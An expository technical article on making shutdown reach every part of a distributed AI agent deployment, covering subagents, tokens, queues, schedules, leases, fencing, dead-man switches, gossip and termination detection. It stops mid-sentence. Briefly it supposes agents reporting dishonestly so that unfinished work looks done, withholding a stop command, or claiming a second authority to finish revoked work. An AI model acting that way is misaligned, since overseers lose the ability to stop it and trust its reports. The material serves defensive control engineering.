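# Engineering shutdown that reaches every part of a distributed AI deployment

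## What has to stop when an AI deployment is shut down

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a step towards a task, carries out the step with software tools, checks the result and repeats. A company that uses agents usually ends up running more than one program. Agents start other agents, set up scheduled jobs, leave messages in queues and send requests to other companies' systems. Ending the top-level program does not stop what it has already started, so shutting down the deployment means stopping all of this activity too.

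The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, a guide from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends automatic emergency shutdowns, with manual ones as a last resort. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the guide treats shutdown as ending a single entity. It argues that "killing the parent does not recall the children" once an agent has delegated tasks, distributed API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other) and started parallel threads.

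This argument is untested, and the reviewer goes on to recommend their own catalogue of controls. But the point is hard to dispute. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* had already proposed that users should be able to terminate every agent their own agent had started. It left open how a company could make sure that agents only start other agents that someone can turn off.

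### The parts of a deployment

An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it. Every agent combines a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out its actions. The model only produces output, so an agent can affect the world only through its harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a separate term, "scaffold", for the software that supplies tools. Here "harness" covers both, since a shutdown has to deal with both. The control plane is the set of systems that start, configure, authorise and stop workloads, as distinct from the workloads themselves. It includes the job scheduler and the service that issues credentials.

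The orchestrator doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is a workload that starts and stops other workloads, which is the control plane's job. In the system that *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes, the orchestrator ends a subtask that has gone off track by listing its identifier in a "cancel" field of its next decision. If operators shut down that orchestrator first, they lose the component that could have stopped the other workloads, unless another component can also stop them.

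*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the usual recommendation, "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is being shut down signals its subagents to shut down too. This works for an orderly exit, but not if the orchestrator has crashed, hung or been killed outright by an operator, as tends to happen in an emergency. The paper also lists time limits after which an orphaned agent shuts itself down, and caps on how many subagents can run at once. Neither of these controls requires the orchestrator to be running.

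Most deployments don't yet use such trees of agents. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to each other. The exception was coding products, which start worker agents in parallel. *MasDrift* (2026) also describes parallel subagents as a feature that has shipped in products for long-running tasks. But most of the problem exists without a tree of agents, because one agent with a credential, a queue and a scheduler can leave almost as much behind.

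### An accounts-payable example

A hypothetical AI deployment pays a company's suppliers. An orchestrator receives the day's invoices and starts three subagents on separate machines: one reads the invoices, one matches them against orders and deliveries, and one submits payments. The subagents reach the company's payment service with an access token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. Each token lasts 15 minutes, and the orchestrator fetches the next one. Submitted payments wait in a queue until a payment worker, a separate program with its own credential, sends them to the bank. A scheduler starts a new run every night for invoices that are still open. The orchestrator has also asked an agent belonging to one supplier to release a held shipment.

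At 16:05 the operator notices that the deployment is paying some invoices twice, and kills the orchestrator. The operator does nothing else.

| Part | State at 16:05 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Three subagents | Running on other machines | They carry on with the invoices they already have, and can submit payments until 16:15 |
| Access token | Issued at 16:00 | It stays valid until 16:15, then lapses because nothing renews it |
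| Queued payment | $18,400, submitted at 16:03 | The payment worker sends it to the bank at 16:20 |
| Nightly job | Set for 02:00 | It starts a new orchestrator with the same fault |
| Request to the supplier's agent | Accepted at 16:04 | The supplier's agent releases the shipment |

The token expires five minutes before the duplicate payment goes out, but this doesn't stop the payment. The payment service checked the token when it queued the payment at 16:03, and nothing checks it again.

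### Five things that outlive a stopped process

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. They name eleven kinds, including tasks, timers, reservations and retry records, and these fall fairly naturally into five groups: child processes, credentials, queued messages, schedules, and operations that an outside service has already accepted.

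Child processes are the programs an agent has launched, including subagents. Even a harness built to clean up after itself can leave one running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a brief period at the start of a run, after the run has taken its lock (the marker that keeps a second run from starting) but before it has installed the code that responds to a stop signal. A kill during this period leaves the command running without a supervisor. It also leaves the lock in place, which may interfere with the next run.

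Revoking an agent's token may not end all of the agent's access. Zhu and Wang point out that the agent may have used the token to obtain another one, or to authenticate a job that will run for days, and that revoking the first token stops neither. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from removing its identity altogether, because an identity that remains may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. In the example, the payment service could refuse the 16:00 token but still recognise the orchestrator as a client entitled to ask for a new one.

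A queued message can still be processed after its sender has shut down. Engineers make queues durable so that work survives the failure of whatever submitted it, and nothing in the queue distinguishes a crash from a deliberate stop. Schedules persist for much the same reason, and they are easier to overlook because nothing is running at the moment of shutdown. Every process in a deployment can be idle while a cron entry (a line in a Unix system's timetable of jobs) is set to start a job at 2 a.m. Webhooks, which start a program when some outside event occurs, pose the same problem, but nobody knows in advance when they will run.

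The fifth group is outside the operator's control. A2A, a protocol through which agents send each other tasks, has a cancel operation. According to the survey of agent frameworks in *Airlock* (2026), its specification provides only for an attempt, "but success is not guaranteed". MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools and data, lets the receiver of a cancellation ignore it. Zhu and Wang defend this design, and they seem right to. The remote work may already be irreversible, so users of a protocol that guaranteed cancellation couldn't always honor the guarantee. In the example, the operator can ask the supplier's agent to hold the shipment, but the supplier decides whether to do so.

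Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds two complications. First, stopping an agent can start new work, for instance where a program begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Someone has to disable that trigger before stopping the agent. Second, stored state, the sixth item on the list, includes saved instructions, shared memory and altered configuration files. These do nothing by themselves, but another agent or a later run that reads them can resume the work.

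### Four questions inside "did it stop?"

An operator who asks whether the deployment has stopped may be asking any of four things: whether someone sent the command, whether it arrived, whether the work has ended, or whether anyone has undone the work's effects. These are easy to confuse because a control panel tends to have one button and one status light.

A log entry at 16:05 answers only the first question. An acknowledgement answers the second, for the one component that sent it. It does not answer the third, though people often assume it does, and Zhu and Wang show why by going through the signals an operator is likely to have. A cancellation acknowledgement shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted a change in a task's status. A process exit shows that one process ended, and a token revocation shows that one issuer will no longer accept that token. In the accounts-payable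 case, an operator could collect all three signals and the $18,400 payment would still go out at 16:20.

How much has to be stopped depends on how far the work has progressed. A task that an agent has only proposed can often be discarded. Once a remote system has accepted the task, it may have an entry in a queue. Once the task is running, it may have passed credentials to something else. Near completion, the task may take effect before the cancellation does. If a remote system provides no way to check, the right answer to the third question is "unknown". Zhu and Wang's protocol returns that answer and does not count a timeout as success.

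The second and third questions can also have different answers in the opposite direction. Suppose a network fault cuts off the payment subagent, so no stop command reaches it. Its token still expires at 16:15, and after that it can submit nothing more, even if the network recovers. Expiring permissions are attractive because they end the subagent's ability to cause new payments even when the stop command never arrives.

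The answer to the fourth question depends on what *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls the commit point, after which the tool that acted can no longer revoke the action by itself. For example, an email has gone out for delivery, or a request has captured a payment. A stop before the commit point prevents the effect, but after it the operator needs to take further action, such as asking for a refund, and may depend on someone else's goodwill to get it. Some harm continues even when no agent is running. In one scenario in *The Law of Stop* (2026), an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and capacity takes days to return.

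Undoing an agent's actions can conflict with ending everything it started. OpenAI's 2023 paper describes an agent that someone stops while it is arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two invitations. The paper suggests that the agent prepare a fallback script in advance to tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The script is sensible, but it runs after the stop with authority it got from the stopped agent, so a shutdown that ends everything would end the script too.

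### Checkpoints and willing agents

An operator could answer the third question with much more confidence under complete mediation, the condition that every action with an outside effect passes through a checkpoint the operator controls. Khan has built such a checkpoint for agent frameworks. Its guarantees depend on this condition and explicitly exclude some channels, among them shared files and shared memory through which a malicious tool could act. In the accounts-payable deployment, a check when the payment worker contacts the bank would catch the duplicate payment, but a check at submission would not, because the payment had already passed that point when the operator acted. None of the operator's checkpoints can recall the request to the supplier's agent, because it left the company a minute before the stop.

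Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. It is a property of the agent, not of the surrounding systems that hold tokens, queues and checkpoints.

OpenAI's paper proposed both that developers make graceful shutdown on request a primary goal of the agent and that users be able to terminate whatever the agent had started. It is disputed how far the surrounding systems can make up for an unwilling agent. It is clearer that a willing agent cannot make up for inadequate shutdown controls in those systems. In the example, the queued payment goes out and the nightly job starts even if the orchestrator stops willingly, because by then neither depends on it.

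### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about shutdown support different conclusions. A proof shows what must follow from its stated assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a deployment that breaks one of them. Zhu and Wang's proofs, for example, cover only endpoints that the operator has registered. Documentation shows what a supplier has committed to do, but the product may do more or less than that. Controlled tests can show that a failure exists and how it happens, but usually not how often. Khan's basic tests use no language model, and Khan treats frequency as a question for a separate study. Measurements provide rates and durations, but only for the systems and conditions measured.

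Incident and field records, such as those of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, show what went wrong outside a planned test. They cover only the cases that someone noticed and published. A drill shows whether one team's shutdown path worked on the day they tried it. Legal texts specify who may or must order a stop, but not whether that person has the technical means to do it. Experiments show how particular models behaved when researchers tried to stop them in particular set-ups, and a newer model may behave differently.

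## Proofs about delivering a stop command over an unreliable network

The three subagents in the accounts-payable example run on separate machines, so the operator can stop them only by sending messages, which the network can lose or delay. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s and have proved a limit on what any exchange of messages can achieve. A later idea makes this limit less of a problem by requiring each worker (any program that does part of the deployment's work) to keep receiving permission to run, so a lost message stops the worker instead of leaving it running.

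### The Two Generals argument

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument in 1975 in a paper on network communication, using two groups of gangsters as the communicating parties. Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) changed the gangsters to generals, and the problem is still named after the generals.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack and lose if only one does. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether it arrived, so A won't attack without a confirmation. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So B needs A to confirm the confirmation, and then A can't tell whether that message arrived.

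Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no finite number of messages is enough. Their proof is by induction on the number of messages that get through before the attack:

1. If no message gets through, B has never heard of the plan, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that some protocol succeeds with k + 1.
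3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived.
4. The generals must both attack or both hold back, so the recipient has to attack even if the last message gets lost.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough after all. This contradicts step 2.

*Common knowledge revisited* shows that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks. This holds even on nights when the messenger gets through every time, because the generals have to allow for the nights when he doesn't. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a version in which messages don't get lost but delivery time has no upper limit, and the generals still can never coordinate.

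The proof depends on strong assumptions. The network may lose or delay any message, the parties have no plan agreed in advance, and they want certainty, not just a high probability. The most important assumption is that each party must act only if the other does.

An ordinary stop command doesn't have this last feature. The worker should stop when the command arrives, whatever the operator knows about it, so the theorem doesn't prove that remote shutdown is impossible. It does apply to handovers. Suppose the operator wants to pay urgent invoices by hand, but only if the payment worker has stopped, since otherwise some suppliers get paid twice. The worker, in turn, should stop only if somebody is taking over, since otherwise nobody gets paid. No exchange of messages over an unreliable network can guarantee both.

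### What retries and acknowledgements achieve

Halpern and Moses describe communication as moving up through levels of knowledge, with each delivered message adding at most one level. The worker learns of a stop command when it arrives, and the operator learns that the worker has it when the acknowledgement arrives. Those two levels are enough for an operator who only wants to know that the command arrived. The generals need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

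Retries make it likely that a stop command arrives. If the network loses 1% of messages independently, the chance that it loses all three copies of a command is one in a million. But the operator has to stop retrying at some point. Dahlin, in lecture notes for a systems course at the University of Texas, considers a sender that quits after 100 failed attempts. The sender can't find out whether the receiver has the message.

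Retries also mean that a worker may receive the same command twice, so each command should name the run it applies to. A second "stop run 41" changes nothing if that run has already stopped, but a delayed copy of "stop the current run" could stop run 42 if it arrives after the operator has fixed the fault and started the new run.

If no acknowledgement comes back, the worker may have crashed before the command arrived, it may have stopped as instructed but its acknowledgement was lost, or it may still be running and paying invoices behind a broken network link. In Halpern and Moses's model, what a party knows depends only on its own history of messages and events. The operator's history is the same in all three cases, so the operator can't tell them apart. A timeout lets the operator decide what to do next, but it doesn't reveal which case is real. Silence would prove that a worker had failed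 only if the network never lost a message and always delivered within a known time, and ordinary networks don't guarantee either.

### Leases reverse the burden

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the authorising system renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea as a way to keep copies of files up to date. A workstation that fetched a file also received a promise that nobody would change the file for, say, ten seconds without its approval. If someone wanted to change the file while the workstation was unreachable, the file server waited until the ten seconds had passed and then made the change.

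The alternative to leases at the time resembled a stop command. In the later version of the Andrew file system, the server notified each workstation when a file changed. If the notification failed, the workstation could keep using the old copy until the next check, up to ten minutes later. A lease expires on its own, so the server doesn't need the notification to arrive. In a shutdown system built on leases, a worker has to stop unless permission reaches it, so a broken link has the same effect as an order to stop.

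How long can a worker go on acting after the operator cuts it off? Say that a lease lasts L = 60 seconds and that no clock runs fast or slow by more than a fraction ρ of true time. The worker starts its countdown when it sends the renewal request. The control plane can grant the lease only after that, so the countdown never starts later than the grant, however long the reply takes. In the worst case the worker has a slow clock, which needs L / (1 − ρ) real seconds to count off L seconds. A worker that loses contact immediately after a grant therefore stops within

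L / (1 − ρ)

seconds of it. If ρ is 0.0002, which would let a clock wander by 17 seconds a day, the bound is 60.012 seconds. Even a terrible clock that is 1% slow gives only 60.6 seconds.

An operator starting a replacement has to wait slightly longer, because the operator's clock may be fast. The safe wait on that clock is L(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), or 60.024 seconds. Gray and Cheriton identify the same two dangerous errors, a fast clock at the server and a slow one at the client. The opposite errors only make leases lapse early and cause some extra traffic.

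Ordinary clock drift hardly matters, but the bound holds only if the drift has a known limit. A frozen clock never reaches 60 seconds, and a virtual machine's clock may not count the time the machine was suspended. It is also easy to start the countdown too late. If the worker counts from when the reply arrives, and the network delays the reply by five minutes, the worker can act for six minutes after the grant. Gray and Cheriton's formula avoids this by subtracting the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the holder's term.

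In the accounts-payable deployment, suppose the payment worker needed a 60-second lease to keep running and the operator stopped renewals at 16:05. The worker would stop shortly after 16:06 at the latest, and the $18,400 payment would still be in the queue at 16:20.

Leases also help with shutdown when a control plane crashes and loses its record of which workers it authorised. It can wait for the longest term it ever granted, after which all the old leases have lapsed. Gray and Cheriton recommend this for file servers. They also describe a server that broadcasts lease renewals for widely used files to every client. When someone wants to change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases on it to expire. An operator could stop a worker in the same way, without contacting it.

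Leases add renewal traffic. If 10,000 workers each renew every 20 seconds, the control plane handles 500 requests a second. Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease kept the total load on their file server within 5% of the load with a lease that never expired. They based this on the activity of a single workstation in the 1980s, so the figure doesn't transfer to AI agents. But it is probably still true for agents that once a lease covers many actions, making it longer reduces the load only slightly.

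### Requests that land late

The bound limits when a worker may send a request, but not when the request takes effect. A worker might check its lease with half a second left, find it valid, and then freeze for two minutes while its language runtime reclaims unused memory. When it resumes, it sends the payment. Or the worker might send the payment promptly, but the network delivers it two minutes later. The documentation of etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate, warns that leases depend on the clocks at both ends and that such pauses can defeat them.

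The remedy is fencing, in which the authorising system gives each new grant a higher number than the last, and each request carries the number of its grant. The receiving system records the highest number it has seen and rejects any request with a lower one.

In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, one client acquires a lock with number 1, pauses, misses its heartbeats and loses the lock. A second client acquires the lock and passes its own number to the external service. When the first client resumes and tries to write, the service rejects the write. etcd provides a small demonstration that anyone can run. The user pauses one client, revokes its lease by hand and lets another client write. The storage program then refuses the first client's write.

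Fencing works regardless of clock accuracy or message delay, provided that the numbers never decrease and every receiving system checks them. The second condition is hard to meet when AI agents act through other companies' services, as they often do. The supplier's agent in the example has no reason to check the operator's numbers.

A service that has received only number 1 will keep accepting it. The standard examples always include a second client that presents number 2, but in a shutdown there may be no such client, so the operator has to obtain the new number and deliver it to each receiving system. Those messages can get lost too. However, a company usually has far fewer payment services than agents, and it can build them to be reachable and to refuse requests whose validity is uncertain. A receiving system can also check the expiry time against its own clock when a request arrives,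 as services do with access tokens.

Neither check helps if it happens too early. The payment service accepted the $18,400 payment at 16:03, when the number was current. To stop the payment, the payment worker would have to compare numbers again at 16:20, immediately before contacting the bank.

### Heartbeats and dead-man switches

A heartbeat is a regular message whose absence suggests failure or lost contact. If workers send heartbeats to the operator, a missing one tells the operator that something may be wrong but doesn't stop the worker. A dead-man switch halts a system when an expected signal fails to arrive, just as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. For remote shutdown, that signal has to go from the operator to the worker, and the switch should run outside the agent's process, since a hung process can't act on its own timer.

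The designer has to choose how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose that signals go out every 10 seconds, that the network loses 1% of them independently, and that the switch trips on the fourth miss in a row. The switch then trips between 30 and 40 seconds after contact fails, with the longest delay when a signal has just arrived and the shortest when the next is about to be due.

The chance that four particular signals in a row all get lost is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. At 8,640 signals a day, a single worker would have a false alarm about once in 32 years, but a deployment with 10,000 workers would have nearly one a day.

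| Misses allowed in a row | Time to trip after losing contact | False alarms for one worker | False alarms among 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–20 seconds | One every 28 hours | About 8,600 a day |
| 2 | 20–30 seconds | One every 117 days | About 86 a day |
| 3 | 30–40 seconds | One every 32 years | About 0.9 a day |
| 4 | 40–50 seconds | One every 3,200 years | About 3 a year |

Requiring one more missed signal before raising an alarm adds ten seconds of delay and, if losses are independent, makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. But real losses come in clusters, because a congested link, a restarting router or an expired certificate blocks every signal for as long as the fault lasts.

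A network that works perfectly except for a complete 60-second outage every 100 minutes also loses 1% of messages on average. But each outage blocks about six signals in a row, so the switch trips about 14 times a day instead of once in 32 years, and it trips for every worker behind the faulty link at the same moment. Allowing a fourth miss doesn't help here. The designer needs to know how long outages last, which can't be worked out from the average loss rate.

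If a script sends the signal automatically, the signal can keep arriving after the operator has lost access to the controls or gone home, so it doesn't prove that anyone is in charge. A signal that a person must renew is stronger evidence, but the system shuts down whenever that person forgets.

### Refusing by default, and what it costs

A fail-closed system does not act when it cannot reach the authorising system. Leases and dead-man switches both work this way. A fail-open system keeps working during an outage, but it also keeps working when something blocks the stop command.

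Failing closed makes the authorising system a single point of failure for the whole deployment. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and a long outage stops every worker, including those that should have kept running. Leases help a little. A worker that renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds normally has at least 40 seconds left, so it can keep running through a shorter outage. A ten-minute lease would outlast almost any brief fault, but the operator might then have to wait ten minutes for a disconnected worker to stop.

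Running several copies of the authorising service makes unnecessary stops less likely, provided that the copies agree on whether the operator has ordered a stop. Otherwise an out-of-date copy could keep renewing leases. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) compares two ways to reach agreement. The classic method, two-phase commit, stalls if its coordinator fails. Consensus algorithms can continue as long as a majority of the copies work, so a service with five copies survives the loss of two. If the network splits, the smaller side can't renew leases, and healthy workers there have to stop.

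For some systems, a sudden stop is itself dangerous. Cutting off the software that runs a ventilator or a reactor's cooling pumps could do more harm than the fault that prompted the shutdown. Leases make this problem harder because the replacement has to wait until the old lease has certainly lapsed. The wait can leave a system with no controller for a minute, which is worth accepting to prevent two controllers from acting at once when the system handles payments, but not when it runs cooling pumps.

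Where "off" isn't safe, the agent should lose its authority when its lease ends, and control should pass to a simpler local controller, such as a fixed program that holds the pumps at a known setting. This program has to run without a lease, so it is a deliberate exception to the shutdown. This exception seems reasonable only if the program is small enough for people to check thoroughly and cannot start other work.

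### Spreading a stop by gossip

An operator with 10,000 workers may not be able to contact each one directly, particularly if part of the control plane is down. Demers and colleagues, in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1987), studied a method called gossip, which needs no central sender. In each round, every machine that has the message passes it to one other machine chosen at random, so the mathematics of epidemics describes how the message spreads.

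At first the number of informed machines roughly doubles each round, so this phase takes about log₂ n rounds for n machines. Later, most messages go to machines that already have the command, and the uninformed share shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each round. This adds about ln n rounds. For 10,000 machines the total is 13.3 + 9.2, or 23 rounds, give or take a few. At one round a second, a stop command would reach nearly every machine in under half a minute, and losing 1% of messages would barely slow it down.

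Reaching the last few machines takes up much of that time, and uninformed machines can shorten it by asking others for the command. If 1,000 of 10,000 machines have not received it, one more round in which informed machines tell others leaves about 400 uninformed. If every uninformed machine instead asks a random other machine, about 100 remain after one round and about one after the next.

Gossip gives only a probability of delivery, and the calculation assumes that machines pick partners at random from the whole network, that no part is cut off, and that every machine passes the command on. A compromised agent that controls its own machine could prevent it from doing so. Machines also need to keep passing the command on for long enough. Demers and colleagues analysed a version that uses fewer resources, in which a machine stops as soon as it contacts one that already has the message, and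 about 20% of machines never received it. Allowing two such contacts on average cut this to 6%, which would still be 600 workers out of 10,000. A lease covers this weakness well, since the permission of a worker that gossip misses still expires.

Demers and colleagues also found that deletions are harder to spread than additions. If machines erase an item, a machine that was offline at the time can come back and spread its old copy to all the others. They solved this with a "death certificate", a record of the deletion that machines keep and pass on like any other item. Similarly, if machines pass on a stop command without keeping a record of it, a machine that was offline during the shutdown may return with its old instructions and start work again. The command therefore has to stay on record for longer than any machine is likely to be offline.

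## Proofs that all delegated work has ended

An operator can't conclude that all work has ended just because every stop command has arrived and every worker says it is idle. One worker may have sent another a task that is still in transit when they report. Both reports are true, but the recipient will start working again when the task arrives.

Computer scientists call the problem of proving that all delegated work has ended "termination detection". *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a computation has terminated when every program in it is passive and no messages are in transit. A passive program has finished its work and can start again only if a message reaches it.

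### Dijkstra and Scholten's signals

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) studied work that starts at one program and spreads as programs pass tasks to each other. They designed a method for the starting program to learn when all activity in the network has ended. The recipient of each message must eventually answer it with one signal.

Each program tracks C, the number of messages it has received and not yet answered, and D, the number it has sent that others have not yet answered. A program with several unanswered messages can answer all but one of them at any time. It can answer the last one only when it has nothing more to send and D is zero, and that answer must go to the program whose message woke it.

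Take a version of the accounts-payable deployment in which the orchestrator starts a reader and a matcher, and the matcher starts a payer.

| Step | Event | Signals the orchestrator awaits | Signals the matcher awaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator sends tasks to the reader and the matcher | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | The matcher sends a task to the payer, and the network delays it | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | The reader finishes and signals the orchestrator | 1 | 1 |
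| 4 | The matcher finishes its own work but can't signal yet | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | The task arrives, and the payer carries it out and signals the matcher | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | The matcher signals the orchestrator | 0 | 0 |

After step 4 all four programs are idle. An operator who polled them then would get four accurate reports that they were idle, even though a payment was about to follow. The orchestrator doesn't report that the work has ended, because it is still waiting for a signal.

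Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the method never announces the end too early. A program that wakes another can't send its own last signal until the other answers. Following the chain of wake-ups back from any busy program leads to the orchestrator, which must therefore still be waiting.

They also prove that the announcement always comes. Once the work has ended, each signal reduces the number of unanswered messages, so the signals eventually stop. A program has no signal left to send only if its C is 0, or if its C is 1 and its D is above 0. Either way, its C is no larger than its D. Every unanswered message adds one to its recipient's C and one to its sender's D, so the total of C across all programs equals the total of D, and C must equal D for each program. No program sends tasks to the orchestrator, so its C is 0 and its D must be 0 too.

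The proof holds for any network, including one in which subagents send tasks back to the agents that started them. But something has to collect the signals, and in the accounts-payable example that would have been the orchestrator, which the operator killed at 16:05. The method also depends on agents reporting honestly. If an agent answers its last message while it still has work to do, or starts a job without sending a tracked message, the method can announce that all work has ended when some is still running.

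### Counting messages and taking snapshots

Signals double the number of messages. To use fewer messages, a system can instead ask every program how many it has sent and received, and compare the totals. *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) develops several such methods for networks that deliver messages late and out of order.

The obvious way to count can go wrong because nobody can check every program at the same instant. Suppose a collector visits the reader and finds it idle, with nothing sent or received since the last count. The matcher then sends the reader a question. The reader starts work, sends the payer a task and keeps working. After the payer finishes the task, the collector visits the matcher, which is idle and has sent one message, and the payer, which is idle and has received one. The totals match and every program was idle when the collector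 visited, but the reader is still working.

Safra's algorithm, which Fokkink and colleagues extend, avoids this by having each program mark itself when it receives a message. If the collector finds a marked program, it discards the result and starts another round. In the example, the payer is marked, so the collector doesn't report that the work has ended.

When a program crashes, its counts are lost. Fokkink and colleagues handle this by keeping a separate count for each program and discarding the counts for crashed programs. Their method requires a detector that reports every crash and never reports a slow program as crashed. Such a detector can't be built on ordinary networks.

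*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) solves the more general problem of recording a consistent picture of a running system without pausing it. The paper shows how a recording can go wrong when one process passes an object, which could be a task, to another. If the channel is recorded before the task is sent, and the two processes are recorded while it is in transit, the task appears nowhere. Recording the processes first and the channel second can make the same task appear twice.

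The Chandy-Lamport algorithm uses a message called a marker. A process records its own state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before any other message. When a process receives its first marker, it immediately records its own state and records the channel the marker came on as empty. On each of its other incoming channels, it records whatever arrives between its own recording and the marker. A task sent before the sender's recording travels ahead of the marker, so it appears in the recorded state of either the channel or the recipient. This works only if channels lose nothing and deliver messages in order.

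Snapshots suit an operator who arrives in the middle of an incident, because nobody needs to have been counting since the work began. However, the programs must already have the marker rules built in. Assembling a snapshot takes time, but the delay does no harm when checking whether work has ended, because termination stays true once it becomes true. Chandy, in *Distributed Algorithms*, calls this a stable property.

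Algorithms for detecting termination are easy to get wrong. Chandy and Lamport cite a complaint that many published methods for detecting deadlock and termination were incorrect. Fokkink and colleagues found a subtle bug in the published version of their own algorithm by using a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible sequences of events for errors. An operator would do better to adopt an algorithm that others have checked than to write a new one.

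### Why idleness is the wrong test

All these methods assume that a passive program wakes only when a message arrives. A scheduler breaks this assumption, since the nightly job in the accounts-payable deployment starts without a message. Termination is then no longer stable, because work can start again after the deployment has terminated. The operator could treat the scheduler as always busy, but then the deployment would never count as finished.

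Credentials fit the model even less well, because a credential is neither a program nor a message. If an agent saved a valid token in a file, any program that reads the file can use the token, but a count of messages would not include it.

Idleness can also be too strict a test. The payment worker may be busy sending salaries, which have nothing to do with the faulty deployment, and waiting for it to finish would delay the answer needlessly. The operator only needs to know whether anything can still happen under the authority it has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for proving that nothing can, a state they call "root-scoped authorization quiescence".

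### Withdrawing an authority everywhere

An authorization root is an original grant of authority from which agents derive other permissions. In the example, it could be the finance department's permission for the deployment to pay suppliers. Each root has a version number, called an epoch, and each permission records the root and epoch it came from.

The shutdown starts with a root cut, in which a central ledger retires the current epoch, say number 7, so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. In the same step, the ledger finalizes a list of every system that must report its status and every handoff of work agents made under epoch 7. The list is complete only if agents register each handoff when they make it, which is a demanding requirement.

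After the cut, anyone who already has a permission can keep using it with a provider (a system that can turn a request into an outside effect) until that provider installs a fence. The fence rejects requests under epoch 7, much as a storage service rejects an old fencing number. News of the cut takes time to arrive, so a provider may accept requests after the cut and before its fence is up. The protocol allows this but requires an exact receipt for each one. The provider sorts requests by their position in its own log, so it doesn't have to compare its clock with the ledger's.

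Fences don't account for work that is moving between providers. Two providers can each truthfully report that they have no open work while a task is in transit from one to the other. Zhu and Wang therefore give each handoff a unique identifier and require it to end in exactly one of three ways: the recipient accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires. If the recipient accepts it, the resulting work goes on the list of work to account for. Matching identifiers is stricter than comparing totals, because a missing message can't cancel out an unexpected one.

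### Workers with a second valid authority

Suppose the matching subagent also works for the company's auditors. Shutting down the invoice deployment shouldn't stop the audit, but the subagent also shouldn't claim to be working for the auditors so that it can finish the faulty invoices.

Zhu and Wang's protocol records every minimal combination of authorities sufficient for a piece of work, and which combination the agent used. If a payment needs approval from both finance and purchasing, it no longer has enough authority once finance withdraws. If either approval is enough, the payment may switch to purchasing's approval and continue, but only after a fresh authorization check. The switch must happen in a single step, can't change or widen the operation, and produces a single-use receipt. Any work the agent has already delegated needs its own switch.

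Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study a narrower operation, the withdrawal of one delegation link. They draw delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent that delegates to the agent that receives the authority. An agent is authorised if at least one path of arrows leads to it from a root. When someone removes link e from graph G, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

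where reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path from a root, and the backslash means "without". These are the agents for which every path used the removed link.

Simpler rules stop either too much or too little. Revoking the matching subagent and everything below it would also stop the audit. Following links only within one company would miss a supplier's agent whose authority depended on the removed link.

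Removing several links at once can also leave an agent with authority it should have lost. If the operator withdraws both the invoice link and the audit link, the matching subagent should lose its authority. But neither withdrawal is enough by itself, so a system that works out the effect of each one separately and combines the results revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on nearly 40,000 sets of two to four links in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. Random graphs don't show how often this would happen in practice, but an emergency shutdown is likely to remove many links together.

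Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one source of authority. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent should have kept running, VERA kept it running every time, while revoking the whole branch always stopped it. VERA's perfect score is expected because the formula defines the right answer. The 47 graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications are more informative. Of these, 31 contained a node with several parents, although the graphs show the code's control flow and not actual grants of authority.

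VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but it relies on another system to deliver the revocation and doesn't track work already under way, such as the queued payment. It also assumes that one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority, so it can't handle a payment that needs two approvals.

### The three verdicts

Zhu and Wang's protocol ends in one of three verdicts:

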